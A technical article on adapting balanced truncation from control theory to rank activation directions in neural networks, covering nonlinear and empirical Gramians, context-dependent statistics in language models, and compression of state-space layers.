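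A second version of the method finds curved coordinates instead of straight directions. It maps each state to a space of nonlinear functions and balances there, using a kernel to avoid computing the map explicitly. Models with 15 and 30 of these coordinates predicted the flow well even at late times, whereas models built on the kernel version of PCA did no better than predicting zero. Both sets of models learned the dynamics with the same kind of regression, so the coordinates probably explain the difference. The drawback for interpretability is that the projection acts in the space of functions, so the activation has no write direction to ablate along.

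### How linear a language model's blocks are

The examples would matter little if the layers of real models were close to linear. *Variance Is Not Importance* tests how linear they are by recording what each block adds to the residual stream on 8,192 tokens and predicting it from the block's input with a linear map. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean the map predicts it perfectly.

| Block of Mistral 7B | $R^2$ |
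|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.452 |
| 15 | 0.580 |
| 25 | 0.638 |
| 31 (last) | 0.930 |

In GPT-2 the value is about 0.95 throughout, though the paper also lists GPT-2 figures for blocks 15, 25 and 31, and the model has only 12 blocks. A ranking computed at an early layer of Mistral relies on gradients through many strongly nonlinear blocks, so rankings from late layers should be more reliable.

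The middle values may be too high, because the paper's description suggests that it computed $R^2$ on the same tokens it used for the fit. Mistral's activations have 4,096 entries, and with that many predictors and 8,192 tokens, ordinary least squares would give an $R^2$ of about 0.5 on its own training data even if the block's output were pure noise. The paper uses ridge regression, which reduces this effect by penalising large coefficients.

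$R^2$ also shares PCA's weakness of measuring errors by their size and ignoring their effect on the output. Replacing Mistral's last block, its most linear, with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71. From the paper's baseline of 11.32 for this model, that is a noticeable increase of about 0.14 in the loss per token.

Replacing several blocks gave much worse results. Over five successive replacements, $R^2$ fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement adds its error to the residual stream and also changes the activations that later blocks receive, so maps fitted to the original activations no longer suit them. $S$ and $G$ also describe the unmodified network, so after an ablation at an early layer, the ranking for a later layer may be out of date. An experiment that ablates several layers should therefore recompute both matrices after each change.

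### Energy functions

The most thorough remedy replaces both Gramians with functions of the state. Jacquelien Scherpen introduced it in 1993, and Corbin and Kramer (2026), in *Nonlinear balanced truncation model reduction through scalable Taylor series*, give a recent account. The controllability energy $E_c(x)$ is half the smallest input energy that brings the system from rest to $x$. The observability energy $E_o(x)$ is half the output energy that the system releases from $x$ with no further input. For a linear system they are $\tfrac12x^\top P^{-1}x$ and $\tfrac12x^\top Qx$. For a nonlinear one they solve partial differential equations, and under certain conditions a curved change of coordinates turns them into

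$$E_c=\tfrac12\sum_i z_i^2,\qquad E_o=\tfrac12\sum_i \sigma_i(z_i)^2\,z_i^2.$$

For a nonlinear system, the singular values are functions $\sigma_i(z_i)$, so a direction's importance depends on how far the state has moved along it. At the equilibrium, these functions equal the Hankel singular values of the linearised system.

This deals with saturation because it uses the output itself in place of its slope. If moving $h$ to a given value costs an input energy of $h^2$, the function for $y=\tanh(10h)$ is

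$$\sigma(h)=\left|\frac{\tanh(10h)}{h}\right|,$$

which is 10 near zero and 1 at $h=\pm1$. The second value is the right one for the two clusters.

A nonlinear change of coordinates can also keep information that a linear projection loses. Corbin and Kramer model a beam fixed at one end and pushed sideways at the other. The tip also moves slightly along the beam's length, but only through a nonlinear coupling. In linear balanced coordinates, this lengthwise motion depends only on the last two of the six coordinates, so deleting them sets it to zero even though the reduced equations are still nonlinear. A quadratic change of coordinates also expresses the motion through products of the kept coordinates, so the reduced model keeps most of it. Something similar would happen in a layer where one entry is always the square of another. If the data are symmetric around zero, the two entries are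 uncorrelated, and no linear reconstruction can recover the square from the other entry.

Curved coordinates are not always worth the effort. Corbin and Kramer reduced a double pendulum from four variables to two and compared the errors in the height of its tip.

| Reduced model | Error in height |
|---|---|
| Linear coordinates, linearised dynamics | 1.61 |
| Linear coordinates, nonlinear dynamics | 0.031 |
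| Curved coordinates, nonlinear dynamics | 0.026 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from keeping the dynamics nonlinear. This is encouraging for ablation experiments, which use linear directions but run the real later layers.

Energy functions are hard to use on a trained network. The method is valid only in a neighbourhood of unknown size around a resting point. Further out, the curved coordinates can fold over themselves, so that two coordinate values describe the same state. A trained network has no resting point, and its data may lie far from their own mean, as with the two clusters. The largest beam model had 768 state variables with a quadratic change of coordinates and 96 with a cubic one.

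Corbin and Kramer consider the theory's requirements a bigger problem than the computation. The Hankel singular values of the linearised system must all be distinct and greater than zero, which excludes the directions someone would most want to delete. To meet this requirement for the beam, they had to treat every state variable as both an input and an output. The product $y=h_1h_2$ fails the requirement because its gradient is zero at the mean.

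The functions are not even unique. Gray and Scherpen (1999), in *On the Nonuniqueness of Balanced Nonlinear Realizations*, give a two-variable example with

$$E_c=\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2),\qquad E_o=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32x_1^2+x_1x_2+\tfrac32x_2^2\right).$$

The usual calculation gives squared singular values of 2 and 1 everywhere. The same $E_o$ can also be written with squared values of $2+(x_1-x_2)^2$ and $1-(x_1+x_2)^2$, because the added cross-terms cancel. Each squared value is the same in both versions along its own balanced axis and differs elsewhere. The form above excludes the second version because it requires each $\sigma_i$ to depend only on its own $z_i$, but Corbin and Kramer note that the functions are still not unique in general.

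### Empirical Gramians

Lall, Marsden and Glavaški (2002), in *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction*, avoid the differential equations by using data from simulations or experiments. Their method needs only standard matrix computations and gives ordinary balanced truncation when the system is linear. The power-grid method of Qi and colleagues is of this kind. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in output after a push of size $c$ along coordinate $i$, their observability matrix has the entries

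$$\frac{\Delta_i^\top\Delta_j}{c^2},$$

summed over time and averaged over several push sizes and several rotated sets of axes. In their test on a single power system made up of a 16-generator and a 50-generator network, this was more accurate than balancing a linearised model and about as fast to simulate.

The measured sensitivity depends on the size of the push. For $y=\tanh(10h)$, starting from the mean, a push of 0.1 gives a squared sensitivity of 58 and a push of 1 gives 1. The second figure is correct if the data lie at $\pm1$. *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms* (2020) recommends choosing push sizes to match the region in which the system operates. In a network, a component's standard deviation is a natural choice.

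The choice of axes also matters. For $y=h_1h_2$, pushing one entry at a time from a mean of zero never changes the output, because the other factor stays at zero. Pushing along the diagonal changes it, so this example needs the rotated axes. But a layer with thousands of entries has far too many diagonals to try. Otto and colleagues criticise the method for this ambiguity in choosing the pushes and for the number of runs it needs.

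### Differential balancing

Another approach still uses derivatives but takes them along the path the system follows. In *Empirical Differential Gramians for Nonlinear Model Reduction*, Kawano and Scherpen (2019) derive the linear system that describes small deviations from one trajectory. The matrices of this system change over time, but both Gramians can still be computed from its responses to impulses and to small changes in the starting state. The Gramians are constant matrices, so the rest of the procedure is the same as in the linear case.

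This removes the need for a resting point, but the ranking holds only for one trajectory and one time interval. In a network, the trajectory is a forward pass, so the result resembles a single-input analysis like Moon's. It also still misses saturation, because deviations around $h=1$ remain tiny.

Kawano (2021), in *Controller Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Generalized Differential Balancing*, looks for one pair of matrices that works at every state. For a system $\dot x=f(x)+Bu$ with output $y=Cx$, the matrix that replaces the controllability Gramian must satisfy

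$$J(x)X+XJ(x)^\top+BB^\top\preceq0\quad\text{for every } x,$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of $f$ and $\preceq0$ means that the left side has no positive eigenvalue. A similar inequality defines the observability matrix. If both matrices exist and $f$ is an odd function, meaning that $f(-x)=-f(x)$, the error bound of linear balanced truncation holds again, with the same factor of two.

This is the only remedy here that restores a worst-case guarantee, but its conditions exclude many networks. The function a network computes must be odd, and it usually isn't if the network has biases or uses an activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Suitable matrices may also not exist. For a slightly stricter form of the inequality, they exist only if any two trajectories with the same input converge. A recurrent network that stores a choice as $+1$ or $-1$ for later use cannot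 meet this condition, because its two states must stay apart.

Where the matrices do exist, they have to allow for the steepest slope anywhere, which is 10 for $\tanh(10h)$. A direction would then no longer rank last just because the data lie outside the steep part of the function, but its squared effect could be overestimated by a factor of 100.

### Finite changes in place of gradients

The easiest change to the procedure is to replace each gradient with an average of gradients along a straight line. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, a method for attributing a network's output to its inputs. Choose a baseline activation, such as the mean $\bar x$, and define

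$$\bar J(x)=\int_0^1 J\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, $\bar J(x)(x-\bar x)$ exactly equals the output at $x$ minus the output at the baseline. The average outer product $\mathbb{E}[\bar J^\top\bar J]$ can then replace $G$, and the other steps stay the same.

The table compares the squared sensitivities that the measures give for the two main examples. All entries have variance 1, so a good measure should match the effect of mean ablation in the last row.

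| Measure | $h$ in $\tanh(10h)$ | Each factor in $h_1h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at the data | $7\times10^{-15}$ | 1 |
| Push of 0.1 from the mean | 58 | 0 |
| Push of 1 from the mean | 1 | 0 |
| Gradients averaged from the mean | 1 | 0.25 |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 100 | no limit for Gaussian factors |
| Mean ablation of that entry | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the gradient along the path corrects the saturated direction's score, because the line from 0 to $\pm1$ crosses the steep part, but it makes the product's scores worse. The product's averaged gradient is $(h_2/2,\ h_1/2)$, which credits half of the output to each factor. The halves add up to the whole output, but removing either factor alone reduces the output to zero. In this example, a method that gives each component a single score can't produce scores that both add up to the total and predict the effect of each separate removal.

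Path averages also take more compute, since using twenty points along each line requires twenty backward passes instead of one. The intermediate points may be activations the network never produces. Path averages made little difference in the Local Interaction Basis experiments.

Keeping the gradients and searching for the effects they missed often takes less compute. The obvious candidates are high-variance directions with low balanced values, since a saturated direction with well-separated clusters usually has high variance. Resampling 50 such directions one at a time on 200 inputs takes 10,000 forward passes, as many as the earlier example used to collect activations. Any direction with a large effect should go back into the kept set. Interactions are harder to search for because there are many more combinations to test. Fifty directions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and testing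 each pair on 200 inputs would take 245,000 passes.

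## Inputs whose statistics change

Even with exact gradients, the ranking can be wrong because the method averages over inputs. A single $S$ and a single $G$ summarize the data fairly only if the inputs are stationary, meaning that their statistics do not change over time, position or context. The linear theory also requires the inputs to be white noise, because otherwise $S$ does not equal the controllability Gramian $P$. Text meets neither condition, since successive words depend on each other, and a page of French, a Python script and a multiple-choice quiz have different statistics.

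### Correlation and drift in text

Inputs can be correlated and still be stationary. Take the system $x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)+u(t)$, where $u$ has variance 1. White noise gives the state a variance of about 5.3. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with distance, successive inputs tend to have the same sign, so their effects add up and the state's variance is about 50. If the correlation is $-0.9$ instead, their effects mostly cancel and the variance is about 0.55. The system and its $P$ are the same in all three cases. $S$ still describes how far the state moves on the data, which determines the effect of an ablation in part, but it also reflects the inputs' correlations.

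Correlation also makes each sample less informative. For a Gaussian quantity with the same correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 10,000 consecutive tokens estimate a variance about as well as 1,050 independent ones. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that sparse features in language models stay active across successive tokens, and for longer in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

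*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that the statistics of activations in two language models change with token position. The estimated intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the activations at a given position, rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant in an artificial stationary signal built for comparison. The correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart also depended on position, which is direct evidence against stationarity. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the span of the previous 500 activations, compared with about 12% for 500 random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

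A covariance pooled over positions therefore mixes several distributions, in proportions that depend on document length. The unusually large first-token activation in GPT-2 small is an extreme example of how activations can differ by position.

### Gramians that change with time

Control theory has an exact treatment of this problem for linear systems. Let the matrices depend on the step $k$:

$$x(k+1)=A_kx(k)+B_ku(k),\qquad y(k)=C_kx(k).$$

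Shokoohi, Silverman and Van Dooren (1983), in *Linear Time-Variable Systems*, extended balancing to systems of this kind. Each Gramian becomes a sequence of matrices, which Chahlaoui and Van Dooren, in *Model reduction of time-varying systems*, compute with two recursions:

$$P(k+1)=A_kP(k)A_k^\top+B_kB_k^\top,\qquad Q(k)=A_k^\top Q(k+1)A_k+C_k^\top C_k.$$

The recursion for $P$ starts from $P=0$ at the beginning of the time window and runs forward, because $P$ accumulates the effects of past inputs. The recursion for $Q$ starts from $Q=0$ just after the end of the window and runs backward, because $Q$ accumulates effects on future outputs. The singular values at step $k$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $P(k)Q(k)$. The balancing transformation $T_k$ also changes from step to step, so the state matrix in balanced coordinates is $T_{k+1}A_kT_k^{-1}$.

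These recursions also cover a fixed system with changing inputs. If the inputs are independent from step to step and have covariance $\Sigma_k$ at step $k$, the state covariance follows the first recursion with $B\Sigma_k^{1/2}$ in place of $B_k$. Changing the inputs' statistics therefore affects the ranking in the same way as changing the weights that write the input into the state.

The ranking can change at every step even when the state has only two entries. Suppose each entry keeps half its value from one step to the next and has its own output. White noise of variance 1 enters the first entry at even steps and the second at odd steps. Once the pattern has settled, the entry that has just received an input has variance $16/15$ and the other has $4/15$. $Q$ is always $\tfrac43 I$. The singular values are therefore 1.19 for the newly excited entry and 0.60 for the other, and the entries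 swap ranks at every step. Averaging $P$ over time gives both entries a value of 0.94, which wrongly ranks them as equal at every step.

*Continuous-time balanced truncation for time-periodic fluid flows using frequential Gramians* (2022) notes that the smallest singular value at one time can in principle become the largest later, but that this is uncommon in practice because crossings are usually brief. *Balanced truncation of linear time-varying systems* (Sandberg and Rantzer, 2004) derives error bounds that hold even when the number of kept states varies over time. If each discarded singular value only rises or only falls, the worst-case error is at most twice the sum of their maximum values. The bound is looser if the values rise and fall repeatedly. Neither bound uses a direction's average value, so a direction that is important only briefly still counts fully.

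A changing system may need only a few directions. Sandberg and Rantzer tested their method on a 24-state model of a diesel exhaust catalyst, linearised around three pulses of injected fuel. One singular value dominated throughout, and a one-state model gave nearly the same step response as the full model.

*Snapshot-based Balanced Truncation for Linear Time-periodic Systems* (Ma, Rowley and Tadmor, 2007) estimates $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$ for systems that repeat with a fixed period, using simulated responses to impulses. The error shrinks geometrically with the number of periods simulated. In the two-entry example, two periods (four steps) are enough to bring the error in both matrices below 0.4%. Text has no period, but an analyst can instead average over many documents at the same position or in the same kind of context.

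Constant matrices are still simpler to use. *Empirical balanced truncation of nonlinear systems* acknowledges that the Gramians of a time-varying system, strictly speaking, depend on time, but uses constant ones as an approximation. Pooling all tokens into one $S$ and one $G$ is the same kind of approximation, and it can fail in two opposite ways.

### A high value for a direction with no effect

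Suppose the state is the residual stream at one token, and the earlier tokens place each input in one of two equally common contexts. In the first, the activation along a direction $h$ has mean 0 and variance 100, but it doesn't affect the output. In the second, the activation along $h$ is always 0, but the output would change by one unit for each unit of activation.

| Quantity | First half | Second half | Average |
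|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Squared sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance times squared sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared change, resampling within the half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared change, resampling from all inputs | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Balancing multiplies the two averages, $50\times0.5=25$, and takes the square root, so $h$ gets a balanced value of 5. But $h$ contributes nothing on any input, because the output doesn't respond to $h$ on the inputs where $h$ is nonzero. The joint objective multiplies each activation by its own gradient before averaging, so its score for $h$ is zero.

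The gap between the two scores has a simple formula. Let $v$ be the variance of the direction in a context and $q$ the squared sensitivity there. If the direction has the same mean in every context, and its movements and the gradients are independent within each one, then

$$\mathbb{E}[vq]=\mathbb{E}[v]\,\mathbb{E}[q]+\mathrm{Cov}(v,q).$$

The left side is the joint score, and the first term on the right is the squared balanced value. The covariance here is $-25$, which exactly cancels the squared balanced value. A balanced value is too high when a direction varies most in contexts where it matters least, and too low in the opposite case.

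This example is consistent with the theorem that Otto and colleagues use. The context is another random input, and the variance of 100 in the first half is twice the overall variance, so the constant $C$ must be 2 and the bound on the mean squared error is 50. (Strictly, the theorem requires nonzero variance in both halves.) The true error is 0, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful.

Resampling from all inputs gives 25 because half of the replacements in the second context come from the first, where $h$ typically lies about 10 units from zero. If the output is linear in the direction on each input, the different ablations have these mean squared effects, where $J$ is the joint score and $\sigma^2$ the squared balanced value:

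| Ablation | Mean squared change |
|---|---|
| Mean ablation | $J$ |
| Resampling within each context | $2J$ |
| Resampling from all inputs | $J+\sigma^2$ |

The last row follows from expanding $\mathbb{E}[g^2(x'-x)^2]$, where $g$ is the gradient, $x$ is the original component and $x'$ is a replacement independent of both. The two kinds of resampling agree for an ordinary direction, where $J=\sigma^2$, but give 0 and 25 for $h$.

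Resampling a direction's value within a context measures what the direction contributes on inputs that really occur. Resampling it from all inputs also measures how the later layers respond to values from the wrong context. That response may be useful to know, but it isn't part of the direction's contribution to normal behaviour, so an experiment that ignores context can appear to confirm a false positive.

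### A low value for a direction with a large effect

The opposite error is to rank a direction too low because it is rarely active. Suppose a direction is 0 except on one input in 1,000, where it equals 10 and moves the output by 10. The output is equally sensitive to it on every input, so its value in $G$ is 1. Its variance is about $100/1{,}000=0.1$, so its balanced value is $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$. An ordinary direction with variance 1 and the same sensitivity has a balanced value of 1 and ranks higher. But on the rare input, removing the first direction changes the output by 10, whereas removing the ordinary one typically changes it by about 1.

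The ranking is correct about the average effect, since removing the rare direction causes a mean squared change of only 0.1. Concluding from the ranking that the direction is harmless would be a false negative. The same mean could come from a change of about 0.32 on every input or a change of 10 on one input in 1,000, and only the second can completely change a model's answer.

Joint weighting doesn't solve this, because it also gives 0.32. It does help if the output is sensitive to the direction only on the rare inputs. The direction's value in $G$ is then 0.001. Separate averaging counts the inputs' rarity twice, so the balanced value falls to 0.01, while the joint value is still 0.32.

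The data may also contain none of the rare inputs. The chance of this is 13.5% with 2,000 random inputs and 82% with 200, so a search that resamples each suspicious direction on 200 inputs would probably miss this direction. About 3,000 inputs give a 95% chance of including at least one rare input.

Ranking by $G$ alone is better when past variance predicts future movement poorly. This is true of steering, where the researcher chooses how far to move, and it can be true of new data on which a direction that previously varied little becomes active. In the example, $G$ scores the rare and ordinary directions equally, which is correct for pushes of equal size. But $G$ is also an average over the sampled inputs, and it can give a high score to a direction that no input ever moves. Multiplying the sensitivity by the largest plausible movement is a reasonable compromise. The largest of 1,000 standard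 Gaussian values is typically about 3.2, so the ordinary direction scores about 3.2 and the rare one scores 10.

Balancing can still work well for rare events if the researcher chooses the output and the samples to suit them. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* applies it to bursts in a turbulent flow, sudden synchronisation in networks of oscillators, and rogue waves. PCA often misses the precursors of such events because they are rare and carry little energy. The output in that paper is the future course of a quantity that becomes extreme during an event, such as the rate at which the flow dissipates energy. A precursor that the system later amplifies can have very large gradients, which partly make up for its rarity. A squared gradient of 1,000 on one input in 1,000 contributes as much to $G$ as a squared gradient of 1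 on every input.

The researchers then tested the directions by building controllers that measured the state with the read directions and pushed it along the write directions. These controllers suppressed the extreme events completely. For rogue waves, which affect only a small part of the domain, the researchers shifted each location to a common origin before computing the directions. This produced a local filter that they could slide across the whole domain.

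### Do language models use different directions in different contexts?

tailcalled (2024) made an early attempt to answer this in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, and called the outcome a null result. tailcalled collected the residual vectors of Llama 3 8B from all layers and tokens of a single short text and computed their singular value decomposition, then projected every layer's update onto the top $n$ directions and looked for the smallest $n$ at which the text was as probable as under the intact model. For one text about the meaning of life, the smallest $n$ was 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions.

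Across four texts, each pair of subspaces overlapped as much as random subspaces of the same sizes would, to within about 1%. In a larger run with 1,291 generated texts, every dimension was used in about half of the texts or more. tailcalled took this as evidence that the model has no dimensions reserved for one subject.

The experiment cannot support much more than that. It ordered directions by size rather than by their effect on the text's probability, as tailcalled acknowledged, and it mixed all the layers together. The text was also short. It had roughly 70 tokens, which over 32 layers gives about 2,200 vectors. Layer updates are differences between these vectors, so projecting the updates onto the vectors' span leaves them essentially unchanged. No text of this length could therefore have appeared to need many more than 2,200 dimensions.

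*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the geometry of activations in Gemma-2 models depends on the task in the context, and suggests that the models use different mechanisms for different tasks. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that an activation's nearest neighbours tend to come from the same word in other contexts, while a larger neighbourhood includes other words. An estimate of dimension can therefore measure how one word's activations vary across contexts or how different words' activations differ, depending on how many neighbours it includes. A pooled covariance contains both kinds of variation.

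In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) modelled the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a mixture of up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and 10-dimensional subspace. Some regions contain one word in varying contexts, and others cover a theme such as films or emotions. They then tested whether changing selected components altered the models' answers as intended. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three tasks concern a fact about an entity, and the last concerns the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

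| Task | Gemma, PCA | Gemma, regions | Llama, PCA | Llama, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 85.7 | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| Language | 56.0 | 64.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Country | 53.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 62.8 |
| Answer position | 77.9 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 70.5 |

The regions did better than PCA on seven of the eight tests. This may be partly because the mixture can offer more vectors to choose from than PCA. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because sparse autoencoders also offer many vectors and did worse than the regions on all eight tests.

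In Gemma, the centres alone were enough for the facts about entities, with 86% accuracy for continent. For answer position, using only the centres lowered accuracy from 80% to 39%. Activations therefore carry information both in which region they belong to and in how they vary within it. Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions and their subspaces to the activations without measuring how sensitive the model's output is to them. Their results therefore concern local covariance and do not test a local version of balancing.

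### Separate fits for each context

The most direct response is to estimate $S_c$ and $G_c$ separately for each context $c$, such as a language, a task or a range of token positions, and balance each pair. In the false-positive example, both fits give $h$ a value of zero.

Fitting each context separately takes more data. By Constantine and Gleich's rule, examining 50 directions in each of 20 contexts would take about 16,600 to 84,000 gradients in total for a layer 4,096 wide. The contexts also can't be too narrow. If each contained only one activation, nothing would vary within it and every direction would score zero.

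Even with sensible contexts, separate fits miss directions that distinguish one context from another. The pooled covariance splits into two parts:

$$S=\mathbb{E}[S_c]+\mathrm{Cov}(\bar x_c),$$

where $\bar x_c$ is the mean activation in context $c$. A direction that is always $+1$ in French and $-1$ in English has no variance in either language, but it may determine which language the model writes. Only the second term includes it. Gradients may miss it too, as they do for a saturated direction with two clusters, so the safest test is to shift activations from one context's mean to the other's and measure the change in the output.

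As an alternative to fixed contexts, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that a learned attention mechanism predicts from earlier tokens and a remainder that carries new information. They assume that only the remainder is uncorrelated over time. Balancing the two parts separately would keep slow changes in context apart from the effects of the latest word, but this would need its own intervention tests.

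### Comparing the fits

If $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases for two $r$-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\|U^\top V\|_F^2,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $r/n$ for random ones in $n$ dimensions. For 50 directions out of 4,096, chance is 1.2%. The comparison should treat read and write directions separately, since two contexts can share one set and not the other. It also needs an upper reference, which comes from fitting two halves of the same context. If French and English overlap by 60%, that is a real difference when two halves of the French data overlap by 95%, but not when they overlap by 62%.

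Overlap gives every direction equal weight and changes if someone rescales the coordinates. A more useful comparison takes the projection $P_1$ fitted in one context and computes its error bound in another:

$$\mathrm{Tr}\left[G_2\,(I-P_1)\,S_2\,(I-P_1)^\top\right].$$

Comparing this error with the smallest error that any projection of the same rank can reach in the second context shows how much error using the directions from the first context adds. Two subspaces that overlap little can still have similar errors if they differ only in directions that hardly affect the output.

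### Testing on shifted data

A random held-out sample comes from the same mixture as the training data, so it cannot show what happens when the mixture changes. The analyst should also hold out whole contexts, for example by computing the directions from prose and running the ablations on program code. If balancing beats PCA on held-out prose but not on code, the ranking depends on the kind of text.

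A check that takes less compute uses only forward passes. It puts the covariance of activations from the new data in the error formula with the old $G$. For example, if the rare direction now equals 10 on one input in ten, its variance rises from 0.1 to 9 and its value from 0.32 to 3, which moves it above the ordinary direction. A large increase in the computed error is a reason to collect new gradients. Because the check assumes that the gradients have not changed much, the old ranking may be unsafe even if the increase is small.

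### Ranking by the worst context

When a rare failure would be serious, the analyst can score each direction by its largest effect in any context. The analyst should then centre the activations on their overall mean. For example, if the rare inputs form their own context and the activation along a direction is 10 on all of them, subtracting that context's mean would make the direction's score there zero.

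The table compares the three example directions. The joint and worst-context columns are square roots, so they are on the same scale as the balanced value.

| Direction | Balanced value | Joint score | Worst context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies in one half, could matter only in the other | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active on one input in 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 10 |

For a subspace, the equivalent aim is to keep the error below a tolerance in every context. No one singular value decomposition gives the best projection for this. A practical method starts with the pooled directions, finds the context with the largest error, adds that context's most important missing direction, and repeats. The final set may be much larger than one chosen for average error, because each context can add directions that the others don't need.

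The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the analyst should find the worst context on one part of the data and measure its error on another. The method can protect only against contexts that someone thought to include.

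## State-space layers, the case closest to the linear theory

The ranking methods so far apply a linear theory to networks that are not linear. Some networks, however, contain a linear system as one of their parts. A state-space layer passes a sequence through the recurrence

$$h(k+1)=Ah(k)+Bu(k),\qquad y(k)=Ch(k)+Du(k),$$

where $u(k)$ is the activation arriving from the layer below at position $k$, $h(k)$ is the state, and training sets the four matrices. These layers are an alternative to attention. Everything the layer remembers about earlier positions is in $h$, which stays the same size however long the sequence gets. A nonlinear function, a mixing of channels and a residual connection surround the recurrence, and a full model stacks several such blocks.

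### Exact Gramians for one layer

If the coefficients are the same at every position, the weights determine both Gramians through the Lyapunov equations, and no data are needed. Many of these layers use a diagonal $A$, which makes the equations easy to solve. With real diagonal entries $\lambda_i$,

$$P_{ij}=\frac{(BB^\top)_{ij}}{1-\lambda_i\lambda_j},\qquad Q_{ij}=\frac{(C^\top C)_{ij}}{1-\lambda_i\lambda_j}.$$

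The Hankel singular values and the error bound are then exact for the map from $u$ to $y$, but they give little information about the whole model. $P$ is computed as if the incoming activations were white noise, so a direction that real activations never excite can still get a high score. $Q$ weights every unit of $y$ equally, although the next step may be an activation function such as GELU, which is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. A direction can therefore have the largest Hankel singular value in its layer and no effect on the model's prediction.

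### Truncating a trained model

In *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, Ezoe and Sato (2024) applied balanced truncation to trained models based on S4, an early state-space architecture. Each layer contained 16 separate linear systems, each with one input and one output. For one task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they trained a model with 128 state variables per system, truncated it, and trained it again.

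| State variables | Trained at this size | Truncated from 128 | Truncated, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 82.2% | – | 83.6% |
| 64 | 81.6% | 50.1% | 83.8% |
| 8 | 80.7% | 50.4% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 79.5% | 50.1% | 83.8% |

Truncation alone reduced the model's performance to chance, even when half of the state was kept. The linear theory allows this, because few of the model's Hankel singular values were small and the error bound was therefore large. After retraining, the truncated models performed better than the model had before truncation. But the retrained models had two rounds of training and the others only one, and a second round helped even without truncation. The experiment also didn't compare balancing with randomly chosen directions, so it shows that truncated models are a good starting point for training but not that balancing chose the right directions.

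### CompreSSM

Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, truncate during training instead. Their method, CompreSSM, pauses training at a few points and does the following in each layer:

1. Compute the two Gramians and the Hankel singular values from the current weights.
2. Find the smallest $r$ for which the top $r$ values add up to a chosen share of the total, such as 90%.
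3. If $r$ is less than 95% of the current state size, balance the layer, keep $r$ directions, make $A$ diagonal again and continue training.

Most runs made four such attempts in the first 10% of training. Cutting this early is safe only if directions that are unimportant at that point stay unimportant. A theorem of Weyl shows that one training step can move each Hankel singular value by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of the change in $(P^{1/2}QP^{1/2})^{1/2}$. This bound can't rule out a slow change of order over thousands of steps, but Chahine and colleagues observed that the order settled early and the values rarely crossed.

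The method was tested on linear recurrent units, a type of state-space layer in which all channels share one state. The table shows the strongest reported compression for each task, except for ListOps and AAN, where it shows the second strongest. Accuracies are averages over the best three of five runs, and state sizes are averages per layer.

| Task | Full state | Accuracy | Reduced state | CompreSSM | Trained small from the start |
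|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 384 | 86.5% | 57 | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| Handwritten digits, pixel by pixel | 256 | 97.3% | 13 | 95.9% | 92.6% |
| ListOps (nested list operations) | 256 | 49.7% | 82 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| AAN (does one paper cite another?) | 256 | 87.3% | 84 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 192 | 84.7% | 95 | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| Pathfinder (are two points connected?) | 256 | 98.3% | 35 | 96.6% | 97.3% |

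CompreSSM clearly beat small models on the first two tasks. Its advantage on ListOps is less certain, since the small model did better at a state size of 110, by 49.4% to 48.2%. On the last three tasks, a smaller state reduced accuracy only slightly even without CompreSSM, so there was little loss to prevent. CompreSSM also trained faster than the full model. On CIFAR-10, a run that ended with 93 state variables was 1.5 times as fast and reached 85.7% accuracy, while a model with 93 from the start was 1.6 times as fast and reached 81.8%.

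These comparisons mix two effects, the benefit of starting large and the benefit of choosing good directions. An experiment on the handwritten digits separates them. Chahine and colleagues cut the state dimension from 256 to 32 in four steps, removing the directions with the lowest Hankel singular values, random directions, or those with the highest values. Removing the lowest barely reduced accuracy. With random removal, accuracy fell at each cut and then partly recovered, ending slightly above that of a model trained with dimension 32 throughout. Removing the highest lowered accuracy, and the remaining 90% of training did not restore it.

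Starting large therefore helps a little by itself, and the ranking accounts for most of the rest. This is good evidence that the top of the ranking matters more than the bottom, but it doesn't test the order within either group or compare the ranking with variance.

In another experiment, they made most of the Hankel singular values of a digit classifier small by penalizing their sum during training, and truncated the model only at the end. The penalty made training about 16 times slower. Accuracy was 95.9% with 256 state variables and 95.8% with 28, but fell to 91.7% with 13. Together with Ezoe and Sato's result, this suggests that the size of the discarded values can predict whether a trained model keeps its accuracy after truncation, despite the nonlinear parts around each layer.

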